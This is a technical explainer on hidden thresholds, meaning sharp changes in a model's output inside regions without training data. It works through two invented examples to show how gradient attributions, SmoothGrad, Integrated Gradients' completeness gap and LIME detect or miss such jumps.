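# Detecting Sharp Transitions in Model Behaviour Where There Is No Training Data

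## What is a hidden threshold, and how does a model come to have one?

A trained machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of numbers, known as features, and returns an output such as a price, a risk or a class. Training fits the function to examples, but the function returns an output for every possible input, including inputs that resemble none of the examples. A credit model fitted to applicants between 20 and 65 will still return a score for an applicant of 90, or for an age mistyped as 900. The output may change abruptly somewhere among such inputs. The usual check on a model, its accuracy on examples held back from training, does not show whether this happens.

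A *sharp transition* is a large change in a model's output across a small distance in its input. An *uncovered region* is a part of input space with little or no training data. When a sharp transition lies in an uncovered region, the input value or surface where it occurs is a *hidden threshold*. Two small invented models, Example A and Example B, illustrate the problem, and all figures for them come from simple arithmetic on their formulas.

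### Height, width and the region behind

Example A has one feature, x1, which runs from 0 to 10. The training data cover only 0 to 6. The model is

f(x1) = 0.2 + 0.02·x1 + 0.6·σ(50(x1 − 8)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes one half at z = 0. The factor of 50 squeezes the S until it is nearly a step. One can read f as a risk score:

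| x1 | 0 | 6 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8 | 8.1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x1) | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.356 | 0.362 | 0.660 | 0.958 | 1.000 |

The *height* of the transition is the size of the change in output, here 0.6. Its *width* is the input distance over which the change happens. The logistic term goes from 1% to 99% of its height within 0.18 of x1, so the width is a little under 2% of the feature's range. The region behind the transition runs from 8 to 10, a fifth of the range. Sampling the jump itself requires a *query*, one evaluation of the model at a chosen input, inside a strip 0.18 wide, but a query anywhere in the last fifth of the range is enough to notice that the model behaves differently there.

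The *Lipschitz constant* L is an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of input distance, so that |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′. A rise of height h therefore needs a distance of at least h/L. For Example A, the smallest valid L over the whole range is 7.52, the slope at x1 = 8. Over the range that has training data, it is 0.02, smaller by a factor of 376. The steepness measured where the data lie therefore does not limit the steepness elsewhere.

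### Two kinds of uncovered region

Example A's threshold lies in an *out-of-range region*, an uncovered region where at least one feature is above or below all of its values in the training data. Such regions are easy to recognise from each feature's minimum and maximum in that data. An *empty combination* is harder to spot because each feature has an ordinary value and only the combination is missing from the data.

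In Example B, the threshold lies in a combination of feature values that no training point has. Two features, x1 and x2, each run from 0 to 10, and the output is 0.2 everywhere except where both exceed 8, where it is 0.8. Of the training points, 10% have x1 above 8 and 10% have x2 above 8, but none has both above 7. If the features were independent, about 1% of the points would fall in the corner where both exceed 8. This corner is a square covering 4% of the input space. It is a *pocket*, meaning a bounded region, enclosed by a sharp transition, where the model behaves differently than it does outside. Two of the square's sides are the jump, and the other two are the limits of the features. The jump has height 0.6 and no width, so the function has no finite Lipschitz constant.

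This distinction matters in ecology, where researchers fit models of where a species can live to the climate of one region and then apply them to others. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014), in *Here be dragons*, measured both kinds of novelty for an Australian shrub, *Acacia cyclops*. Of the 10,785 places worldwide that lay within the reference data's range on every climate variable, 6,617 (61%) had distorted correlations between the variables. Checking each variable's range separately would have flagged none of them, though an unusual correlation doesn't prove that no data lie nearby. *Predicting to new environments* (2012), also about species models, warns that modellers tend to overlook such combinations when they visualise what a model does.

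The more features a dataset has, the more combinations of their values have no training examples. Thirty features, each either "low" or "high", make about 1.07 billion combinations, so a million training examples can cover fewer than one in a thousand. Some gaps also come from how the data arose. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mentions an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

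Predicting a model's response to a combination of features that is missing from the data requires an assumption from outside the data. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study an extreme case in which every training sample has a single active feature and the test inputs have several, as when a laboratory has tested each drug alone and wants to predict the effects of mixtures. They prove that the response to unseen mixtures can be recovered if it is the sum of one-feature effects and interaction terms that act on weighted sums of the features. The random noise must enter inside the interaction terms, and the total interaction must strictly increase or strictly decrease with the noise. Without some restriction of this kind, the single-drug data are compatible with any interaction, including a sudden one.

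### Why held-out accuracy carries no information about either jump

Between 0 and 6, Example A differs from the straight line 0.2 + 0.02·x1 by at most 0.6·σ(−100), about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is far below the precision with which a computer normally stores such numbers. Held-out examples come from the same source as the training data, so they also lie between 0 and 6. The two functions therefore get the same score on them, whatever the true labels are and however many examples are added. Example B and the constant 0.2 also get the same score as each other, for the same reason.

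Suppose the region is merely thin, and one example in 10,000 falls there. A test set of 10,000 examples then has a 37% chance of including none from the region. If it includes one and the model gets it wrong, accuracy drops by 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice.

The process behind the data may really have a threshold at 8, in which case the jump is correct and the straight line is the faulty model. The data are not enough to tell which model is right.

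The general name for this is *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. Its simplest demonstration is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the duration of infectiousness D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The paper gives two parameter settings that fit the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. A milder case is easy to construct by hand. Setting β = 0.2 with D = 10 days or β = 0.6 with D = 2 days gives growth of 0.1 per day, but the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15% with the first setting and about 1.5% with the second.

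The same freedom exists in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies' accuracy had a mean of 0.759 and a standard deviation of 0.001. The standard deviation rose to 0.024 on heavily pixelated images but was 0.003 on brightened ones, so not every departure from the training data makes the copies differ this much. The differences in average accuracy show that training did not fully determine how the model behaves on pixelated images, leaving it to depend on the random seed, but they do not show that any copy contains a sharp transition.

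Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) illustrate hidden thresholds in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They trained two classifiers on 80% of a two-feature version of the iris data, a set of flower measurements, and both reached an accuracy of 0.78 on the rest. One was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its map of the input plane has a small square of one class inside a region of another. The other was a support vector classifier, which separates classes with smooth boundaries. It assigns an unexpected class to the top left corner, far from the data. No training data supports either of these regions.

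### How trees fill the gap

In a region without training data, a model's behaviour depends on the type of model and the training method. A decision tree repeatedly compares a feature with a threshold, which divides the input space into boxes called leaves. In the usual version, each leaf has a constant output, the average of the training targets inside it. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) points out that a forest's prediction is therefore always a weighted average of training targets and can never fall outside their range.

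Tree-building procedures usually take their candidate thresholds from the midpoints between neighbouring training samples, as *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes. No such threshold can lie beyond the outermost sample, so the prediction stays flat outside the training range. *Beyond the exoplanet mass-radius relation* (2019) reports a random forest whose predicted radius for the planet TOI-163 b is the same for any stellar temperature below 4500 K, including temperatures outside the training range. The prediction is flat because each leaf predicts a constant. In *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) put a more flexible regression model in each leaf, and their tree continues the trend beyond the data.

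So a tree trained normally on Example A's data would have no jump at 8. But if two neighbouring samples inside the range lie at 3 and 7 and have very different targets, the tree may jump at 5, only because 5 is halfway between them.

Combining trees can also produce pockets. If one tree predicts "high" when x1 exceeds 8, another predicts "high" when x2 exceeds 8, and a third always predicts "low", their majority vote is "high" only where both features exceed 8, as in Example B. Every leaf contains training data, but the square where the two "high" leaves overlap contains none, and the majority vote is "low" on every training point. This example is constructed, and real training would produce these trees only with noisy labels or unlucky resampling. But Laugel and colleagues did find a pocket in a forest of three trees that was 98% accurate on held-out points from an artificial data set of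 two interlocking half-moons. Their sampling test for unsupported regions found a red square inside the blue area with no red training point in it.

### How ReLU networks fill the gap

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it with zero if it is negative. Each unit's output is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other. The output of a network of these units is a patchwork of flat or tilted planes. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that the outermost pieces continue without limit, because there is no data out there to make training add another kink. Their example is a network fitted to x² on the range −3 to 3. If its slope near 3 is about 6, the network continues roughly as 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36.

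A network with finitely many kinks must eventually become straight. Xu and colleagues found that trained ReLU networks do so almost immediately outside the training range. When they fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions there, along directions from the origin, R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) always exceeded 0.99. Their proof covers only two-layer networks in an idealised, infinitely wide limit, but their experiments varied depth, width and learning rate. Networks of sigmoid units level off instead, and Rocha and colleagues point to earlier findings that networks with high-dimensional inputs often drift towards a constant, roughly the best single guess for the training data.

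A ReLU network trained on Example A's data would therefore most likely continue at a slope of 0.02 and return about 0.36 at x1 = 8 and 0.40 at x1 = 10, so ordinary training probably would not produce the jump.

It would not remove one either. Add to the network the term

7.5·max(0, x1 − 7.96) − 7.5·max(0, x1 − 8.04),

which takes two ReLU units and rises from 0 to 0.6 between 7.96 and 8.04. Both units output zero on every training input, so the training error does not depend on their weights and gives no push to change them. (Weight decay, a common extra penalty on large weights, would slowly shrink them.) If such a pair is left over from earlier training on other data, or if someone has put it there on purpose, further training on the range 0 to 6 has no reason to disturb it. Example B leaves the same kind of room. A unit that switches on only where x1 + x2 exceeds 17 is silent on all the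 training data, since every training point has one feature at or below 7 and the other at or below 10.

### Local explanations and surrogate models

Anyone who suspects a hidden threshold is likely to try the standard tools for explaining models first. A *local explanation* explains a single prediction. It is usually either an *attribution*, a number for each feature meant to measure how much that feature contributed, or a *counterfactual*, an input close to the given one that receives a different prediction.

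A *surrogate model* is a simple model, such as a straight line or a small decision tree, fitted to the outputs of a complex model to explain it. It can imitate the complex model everywhere or only near one input. Its training data come from querying the complex model rather than from observing the world.

Many of these queries fall in regions the training data does not cover. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) count this among the field's basic mistakes, because models fitted to the same data with similarly high test performance make different predictions there. This is a strong objection when the goal is to learn about the world from a model. But they grant that such queries do yield insight into the model itself, for purposes such as debugging and robustness checks. Looking for a hidden threshold is a check of that sort, and the problem with explanation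 methods here is more often that their queries stay too close to the training data.

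## What do gradient-based explanations show near a sharp transition?

The *gradient* of a model at an input is the set of slopes of the output, one for each feature. Each slope is how fast the output would change if that feature alone moved by a tiny amount. Standard software computes the gradient of a neural network in one backward pass, and many explanation methods start from it. The plain gradient uses slopes only at the input being explained. SmoothGrad averages slopes at random points around that input, and Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a line to it from a *baseline*, the reference input against which an attribution is measured. Where a method computes the slopes mostly determines whether it registers a sharp transition.

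### The slope at one point

The plain gradient gives feature i the attribution ∂f/∂xᵢ. For Example A the slope is

f′(x1) = 0.02 + 30·σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), with z = 50(x1 − 8).

At x1 = 5 the second term is about 10⁻⁶⁴, so the gradient is 0.02. Anyone who extends that slope from 5 to 9 forecasts an output of 0.38, where the model returns 0.98. Moving closer to the threshold barely helps:

| x1 | 5 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 8 |
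|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.219 | 7.520 |
| Straight-line forecast for x1 = 9 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 8.18 |

The slope is correct at all of these points. At a distance of 0.2 from the threshold, it is still almost the ordinary slope. At the threshold, it is so large that a forecast based on it is absurd, though it would alert anyone who saw it.

On the far side of the transition, at x1 = 9, the gradient is 0.02 again, so an explanation of the high prediction there looks the same as an explanation of the low one at x1 = 5. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) criticise gradients for this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their example is the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason the output differs from its value at x = 0.

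The gradient is even less useful when the step is exact. A decision tree's gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundaries between leaves, where it doesn't exist. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) work on models for loan decisions, many of them tree-based, and rule out gradient methods for such models for this reason. The same problem can arise in neural networks through their inputs. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which covers banks' systems for stress tests and loss forecasts, notes that these systems often sort continuous quantities such as loan balances into discrete buckets.

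Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) show in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that even the sign of a gradient may be correct only within a neighbourhood whose size depends on the input. In their example, the classifier σ(x²), raising x from −0.5 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.56 to 0.50, and raising x further to 1 increases the probability to 0.73. The gradient at −0.5 is correctly negative, but it doesn't reveal the later rise. In Example A the sign is right everywhere and only the magnitude goes wrong, but there too the gradient doesn't show how far from the input it holds.

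### Averaging slopes over a neighbourhood

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, started from a different complaint. Gradient maps of image classifiers, which mark the influential pixels, look noisy, and they suspected that the slopes fluctuate sharply over distances too small to mean anything. They therefore add random noise to the input n times and average the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + s·Zₖ),

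where each Zₖ is a draw of standard normal noise and s is its width. A wide enough s reaches beyond the input's immediate surroundings, so in principle SmoothGrad can pick up a jump some distance away.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. For a continuous model, the average slope over noisy inputs equals the slope of the averaged output, F(x) = E[f(x + sZ)]. Take a jump of height h at the point c. Its contribution to F(x) is h times the chance that the noisy input lands beyond c, which is h·Φ((x − c)/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating with respect to x, and writing t for the distance from x to c, gives an extra slope of

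h·φ(t/s)/s,

where φ is the standard normal density. The formula is exact for the averaged output of a true step and very close for Example A, whose jump is narrow compared with the noise.

At x1 = 5 the distance is 3 and the height is 0.6. With s = 1 the extra slope is 0.0027, so the expected SmoothGrad value is 0.0227 instead of 0.02. With s = 3 the extra slope is 0.048 and the expected value is 0.068. This is the maximum, because for a given distance t the extra slope peaks at s = t, where it equals 0.242·h/t. The best noise width is therefore the distance to the threshold, which nobody knows in advance. Zhou, Wang and Ma (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, point out that users set the width by hand or by rule of thumb. Even an average slope of 0.068 could just as well come from a model that rises gently.

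The formula's 0.0227 is the average over infinitely many samples, and almost no run of 100 samples returns it. With s = 1, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of the 100 noisy inputs lands in the strip where the jump goes from 1% to 99% of its height. There is about a 4% chance that at least one lands in the steeper middle half of the strip, which holds 80% of the rise. A run with no input in the strip returns 0.02, and a single input in the middle half adds between 0.027 and 0.075 to the average.

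Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the input range gave the best balance in their images, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. In Example A, that noise level corresponds to s between 1 and 2. The chance that at least one of 50 samples lands in the middle half is then roughly 2% at s = 1 and 25% at s = 2.

A small spread among the sampled gradients does not show that their average is accurate either. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, studied the same averaging in robotics, where contact and friction produce jumps. For an exact step, every sampled gradient is zero, so their average is zero with no variance, but the true slope of the averaged output is not zero. They call the similar problem in steep but continuous functions *empirical bias*. Their simplest illustration is a random number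 that is 0 with probability 1 − β and 1/β with probability β. Its mean is 1 for any β, but when β is small, nearly every batch contains only zeros and so has no spread. Similarly, halving the width of a steep section halves the chance of sampling it and doubles its slope, so the mean is unchanged but the typical batch is more misleading. In a simulated friction task, an optimiser that followed averaged gradients made fast progress at first and then got worse, because the gradients did not reflect the point where the object slides off a box.

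### What the outputs add

A noisy input that lands past the threshold has an ordinary slope but a very different output, and SmoothGrad uses only the slope. One can instead estimate the slope of F from outputs alone, as the average of (f(x + sZ) − f(x))·Z/s. Suh and colleagues prove that this kind of estimate is correct on average even when the function has jumps, though it is often noisier. In Example A, from x1 = 5 with s = 1, the chance that at least one of 100 samples lands beyond 8 is 13%, about three times the chance that one lands in the middle half of the strip. With s = 3, a sample beyond 8 is practically certain, but the chance that one lands in the middle half of the strip is still only about 51%.

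Comparing outputs with gradients gives an explicit test. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reason that if the outputs in a neighbourhood vary a lot and the function is smooth, its gradients must vary too. They flag a likely discontinuity when

v + ε < 2(1 − c)·Var[f]/s² − 2·‖g‖²,

where v is the variance of the sampled gradients, ε a margin for sampling error, g the mean gradient and c a tolerance for departures from a quadratic shape, which they set to 0.3. They built the test for reinforcement learning, but SmoothGrad's samples contain everything it needs if one keeps the outputs.

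If Example A has an exact step at 8 instead of the logistic, and the test is run from x1 = 5, every gradient is 0.02, so v is zero. With s = 3, the variance of the output is about 0.069 and the right-hand side is about 0.010, so the test flags the jump unless the margin is larger than the gap between them. With s = 1, 87% of batches of 100 contain no sample beyond 8. The outputs in such a batch lie exactly on a straight line, so the test doesn't flag the jump. No comparison of outputs and slopes could detect it from that batch, since neither contains anything unusual.

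Onoda and colleagues also offer some evidence that empirical bias is not a problem in every task. A method that only controlled the variance of the gradients did well on standard simulated robotics tasks without detecting discontinuities. Those tasks involve plenty of contact, but nobody had deliberately placed a threshold in a region that the samples seldom reach.

### Integrated Gradients and its built-in check

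Sundararajan and colleagues proposed *Integrated Gradients* to solve the problem of flat regions. The method goes in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the slope on the way. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. For Example A with baseline 0 and input 9, the single attribution should therefore be 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. Of this, 0.18 comes from the gentle slope and 0.60 from the jump.

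Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points, and the sum can only include slopes at those points. Taking the midpoints of 20 equal steps puts one point at 7.875 and the next at 8.325, on either side of the steepest part. The sum is 0.21. A few other step counts give:

| Steps | 14 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of attributions (should be 0.78) | 2.55 | 0.21 | 1.45 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

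With 14 or 50 steps, one point falls close to 8, and the sum applies the very steep slope there to a whole step. The values settle only when the steps are clearly narrower than the jump. With 200 steps, each step is 0.045 wide, a quarter of the jump's width.

The difference between the sum and the true change in output is the *completeness gap*. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* that, for sums of this type, the gap exactly equals the numerical integration error. A large gap therefore means that the sampled points missed changes in slope between them, as happens when there is a jump on the path. In Example A, the gap at 20 steps is 0.57, or 74% of the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues advise users to check the sum and add steps if it is off. They intended this as quality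 control for the explanation, but the check can also help detect jumps, so it is worth finding the source of the gap before adding steps to remove it.

A few more queries can locate the source, by evaluating the model at both ends of every step and comparing the change in output with the midpoint slope times the step's length. Between 7.65 and 8.10, Example A's output rises by 0.605, of which the slope accounts for 0.035. In the next step, the output rises by 0.013 and the slope accounts for 0.009.

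Only the unexplained gap reveals the jump, and a fully accurate attribution has no gap. A straight line rising by 0.087 per unit would also receive an attribution of 0.78. Some newer variants remove the gap by design. *IG-Lens* (2026), which attributes a language model's output probability to its layers, credits each step with the change in output observed across it. The sum is then right for any number of steps, so it can't be used to test for a jump. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) discusses variants that weight some parts of the path more than others. This generally breaks completeness, so a gap appears whether or not there is a jump.

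### How large a gap is suspicious?

Ordinary curvature also leaves a gap when the steps are few, so the test needs an estimate of how large a gap is normal. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a standard error bound for a sum that takes the slope at the end of each step. The error is at most L·d²/(2m), where d is the length of the path, m is the number of steps, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the slope rather than the output. According to the paper, the bound depends on the model's smoothness along the path, not on whether data support the path. The bound is of limited help because it can be very loose. In Example A, L is about 144 on the path from 0 to 9, so guaranteeing an error below 5% would take about 150,000 steps, although a few hundred are enough in practice. L also can't be estimated from the training range, between 0 and 6,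 because it is practically zero there. The output's own Lipschitz constant has the same problem.

The number of steps needed varies widely between models. Sundararajan and colleagues usually got within 5% using 20 to 300 steps, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which they call highly nonlinear. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) splits the attribution among routes through an image network. On 1,012 images of a 3, the gap was below 1% of the output change at 8 steps, the fewest tested, and shrank quickly as steps were added. Language models needed more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried 100 to 1,500 steps and found that Falcon, Llama and Mistral models settled at around 500, while a Qwen model was more erratic and the experiments used 1,000 steps for it. *GNN-VIEW*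 (2026), on networks that model weather and climate, reports gaps that still varied a good deal between predictions at 4 steps.

A gap of 74% at 20 steps would stand out in the image network but might be routine in a language model. Comparing the gap with those on many paths inside the same model's training data is more informative than applying any fixed limit. Adding steps also helps distinguish a smooth model from a sharp transition. The gap shrinks steadily for a smooth model. For a narrow jump, it varies erratically, as in the table above, and then drops sharply. For an exact step, it persists however many steps are used, because completeness holds only for continuous functions.

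Two lines of work eliminate the gap, each with a trade-off. Feng and colleagues build graph networks entirely from polynomial operations, so that a fixed number of well-chosen points gives the exact integral. Eight points suffice for their four-block network. That network's output is a polynomial of degree at most 16, which can't change sharply enough to reproduce Example A's jump on the path from 0 to 9 while staying between 0 and 1. Their guarantee doesn't cover ReLU networks or softmax probabilities. Merrill and colleagues allow jumps in the model and extend the method to handle them. When the path crosses a jump that depends on one feature, the method attributes the whole jump to that feature, as *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) explains. For an exact-step version of Example A, the attribution from 0 to 9 would be the correct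 0.78.

### Paths that miss the jump

All of this happens only when the path crosses a jump. In Example A, with baseline 0 and input 7, the attribution and the change in output are both 0.14, so the gap is zero for any number of steps. The gap is also zero for a path from 8.5 to 9.5, which lies beyond the threshold. People mostly explain predictions for inputs that resemble the training data, and if the baseline is, say, the average training example, these paths never go past 6 in Example A.

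Example B is less hopeless, because a straight line between two well-supported inputs can cross an empty combination. The line from (7, 10) to (10, 7) enters the corner square at (8, 9), where the output jumps up by 0.6, and leaves it at (9, 8), where the output drops by 0.6. The output is 0.2 at both endpoints and every slope along the path is zero, so the gap is also zero. Comparing each step separately would reveal this pocket, since a third of the line lies inside it. A path from (5, 5) to (9, 9) crosses the boundary only once and leaves the full gap of 0.6.

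That second path, like the one from 0 to 9 in Example A, ends beyond the threshold. Someone had to choose that endpoint because the gradients don't locate it, and a single query there already returns the surprising output. The gradients add an estimate of what the output would have been without a jump, which is useful when nobody knows what to expect.

Corners are also hard to detect with SmoothGrad. In Example B, its sampled gradients are all zero. Even the slope of the averaged output, which one could estimate from outputs, is tiny at (5, 5), because the noise has to push both features past 8 at once. If the high output continues beyond the feature limits, the slope in x1 is 0.0000036 with s = 1, about 740 times smaller than the extra slope from a threshold in x1 alone.

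### Curvature and unstable explanations

A gradient-based explanation can change a lot when the input and the model's output hardly change, so an unstable explanation does not by itself show that a sharp transition is nearby. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images so slightly that people could hardly see it, and made the explanation match an arbitrary target, such as the explanation for a cat when the picture showed a dog. They did this for six explanation methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by about 0.001.

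They traced the effect to curvature. The inputs that share one output value form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends strongly, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way. For networks of softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU with a sharpness setting β, they proved that the gradient's direction changes by at most β·C·d over a distance d along the surface, where C depends on the weights. A ReLU corresponds to an infinite β, so the result sets no limit for it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) derives a similar result for Integrated Gradients in a single-layer model, where stability depends on the curvature of the activation function and the size of the weights.

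The stability of an explanation is a poor guide to hidden thresholds. Dombrowski and colleagues' images had highly unstable explanations while the output stayed almost constant, because a ReLU network can have sharp kinks without any jump. A jump further away also leaves the explanation stable. If we add a second feature to Example A through the term 0.02·x2, each feature accounts for half of the total slope at x1 = 5. The share of x1 is still only 52% at x1 = 7.8, but it is 99.7% at x1 = 8. Someone who perturbs the input at x1 = 5 by a full unit in either direction sees no change in the explanation.

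The remedy that Dombrowski and colleagues propose can also make an explanation respond to a transition some distance from the input. They compute the explanation after replacing every ReLU with a softplus whose β is around 1, and show that for a one-layer network this is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples, up to the exact shape of the noise. The pair of ReLU units from the previous section, which produces a rise of 0.6 between 7.96 and 8.04, outputs zero at x1 = 5. With β = 1, the softplus versions add 0.027 to the slope there, more than doubling it, in one backward pass and without relying on random samples to land in the transition. However, the effect depends on how the network's weights are scaled. If the same two units multiply their input by 100 and their output by 1/100, the original model is unchanged but the added slope vanishes.

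Potyka and colleagues object to smoothing in general. They argue that a faithful explanation of a model that behaves discontinuously should also change abruptly, and that it is fair to demand stable explanations only when the model is stable. By that standard, the slope of 7.52 at x1 = 8 is the most useful number any of these methods can return for Example A. Smoothing would hide it, since SmoothGrad with s = 1 has an expected value of 0.26 there.

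## What does a local surrogate model such as LIME show?

Local surrogate models work from a model's outputs instead of its slopes. The best-known is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME queries the model at many artificial inputs, gives more weight to those near the explained input, and fits a linear model to the results. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works on decision trees. Whether a hidden threshold affects the explanation depends on where the artificial inputs lie.

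### The default procedure

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default version for tables of continuous features:

1. LIME cuts each feature into p bins that hold equal shares of the training data. The default is p = 4, so the inner edges are the quartiles. The outermost edges are the smallest and largest training values.
2. For each artificial input, and separately for each feature, LIME picks a bin at random with equal chances. It then draws a value from a normal distribution that has the mean and standard deviation of the training data in that bin and stops at the bin's edges. The default is 5,000 artificial inputs.
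3. LIME codes each feature of an artificial input as 1 if it lies in the same bin as the explained input, and as 0 if it doesn't. An artificial input with k zeros gets the weight exp(−k/(2ν²)). Here ν is the *bandwidth*, the setting that fixes how far from the explained input a surrogate model looks.
4. A weighted linear regression predicts the model's output from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the attributions.

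Garreau and von Luxburg give the default bandwidth for d features as √(0.75d), while the LIME documentation gives 0.75√d. The figures below use the first value for the default version, but the difference hardly affects them.

Suppose the training data in Example A are spread evenly from 0 to 6. The bins are then 1.5 wide, and x1 = 5 falls in the top bin, from 4.5 to 6. With a single feature, the coefficient is the average output in that bin minus the average output in the other three, which is 0.305 − 0.245 = 0.06. A user would read it as "x1 > 4.5 adds 0.06". Any other input in the top bin gets the same explanation, apart from random noise, because the procedure uses only the bin that the input falls in.

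### Where the default version queries the model

All the artificial values LIME generates lie between the training minimum and maximum. So in Example A, LIME never queries the model above 6 when it explains an input from the training range, however many samples it draws. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that, with enough samples, LIME's coefficients depend on the model only through weighted averages of its output over these artificial inputs. LIME therefore gives the same explanation for Example A and for the straight line 0.2 + 0.02·x1.

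An outlier in the training data barely changes how far LIME's artificial values extend. Adding a single value of 9.5 to a thousand ordinary ones moves the top bin's upper edge to 9.5, but the bin's mean and standard deviation change little, so the chance that an artificial value exceeds 8 stays below one in a million.

Their theorem does not cover explained inputs outside the bins, such as x1 = 9. According to the documentation, LIME uses the explained input as its first sample, so it queries the model there once and gets 0.98. If the software puts 9 in the top bin, this output is combined with about 1,250 ordinary ones and raises the coefficient from 0.0600 to 0.0605. LIME also returns the surrogate's prediction for the explained input, which is about 0.31. Within the training range, the surrogate's prediction is always within 0.015 of the model's output, so a gap of 0.67 is a clear warning.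 However, few users would check this gap, and they would first have to pick an input beyond the threshold.

Example B is different because LIME samples the features independently, so very roughly 1 in 100 of the 5,000 samples, or about 50, land in the corner square, all with the high output. The estimate is rough because the normal distribution in the top bin only approximates the true share above 8.

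The explanation hardly reflects this. At (5, 5), if 5 lies below the top bin of each feature, both coefficients are about −0.007. But anyone who keeps the 5,000 raw outputs and looks at the largest ones will find the pocket immediately. The number of samples that land in the pocket falls quickly if it depends on more features. A pocket that requires three features to be in their top 10% contains about 5 of the 5,000 samples on average, and one that requires four contains 0.5.

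### Rectangles and decision trees

The value of −0.007 follows from a formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derive for a function that is 1 inside a rectangle A and 0 outside. They assume that A lies within one bin of each feature. Let I be the share of samples from those bins that land in A, and let D be the number of features for which the explained input lies in a different bin from A. The coefficient of a feature for which the bins match is

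I·exp(−D/(2ν²)) / (pc)^(d−1),

and for a feature for which they differ it is

−I·exp(−(D−1)/(2ν²)) / ((p−1)(pc)^(d−1)),

where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p)·exp(−1/(2ν²)). In Example B, I is about 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and c is 0.787. Multiplying by the height of 0.6 gives −0.007 for both features at (5, 5). At (9, 5), where only x1 shares a bin with the square, the coefficients are +0.022 for x1 and −0.010 for x2.

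The model is flat around (9, 5), and the square is 3 units away. The coefficient is positive because LIME measures distance by counting mismatched bins, so a distant rectangle still counts as fairly close if it lines up with the explained input along one feature. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this with a two-feature regression tree trained on a function with a single bump. They used LIME to explain one input near the bump and two far away but aligned with it, and the first feature's coefficient stayed high for all three.

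They regard this as an artefact, since an explanation should be close to zero where the model is flat. For someone looking for a pocket, it is a rare case in which the explanation of an ordinary input is affected by something elsewhere. The effect is hard to interpret, however, because a decision tree's output is a sum of such rectangles, one per leaf, and its LIME coefficients add up the contributions of all of them. Garreau and von Luxburg also expect alignments to be less common when there are many features.

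### Sampling around the input

Users can switch off the binning. *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) describes a version that draws the artificial inputs from a normal distribution centred on the explained input, then uses a second bell-shaped function to give closer inputs more weight. The LIME package centres the distribution on the training mean unless the user turns on the sample_around_instance setting.

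That setting matters in Example A, where the training mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.73. About 2 of 1,000 samples lie beyond 8 when the sampling is centred on the mean, compared with about 42 when it is centred on x1 = 5. The weighting then reduces the share of those 42 samples to only 0.2% of the total weight, using the package's default bandwidth for one feature, 0.75 standard deviations. This happens because sampling with width s and weighting with bandwidth ν is equivalent to unweighted sampling with the smaller width sν/√(s² + ν²).

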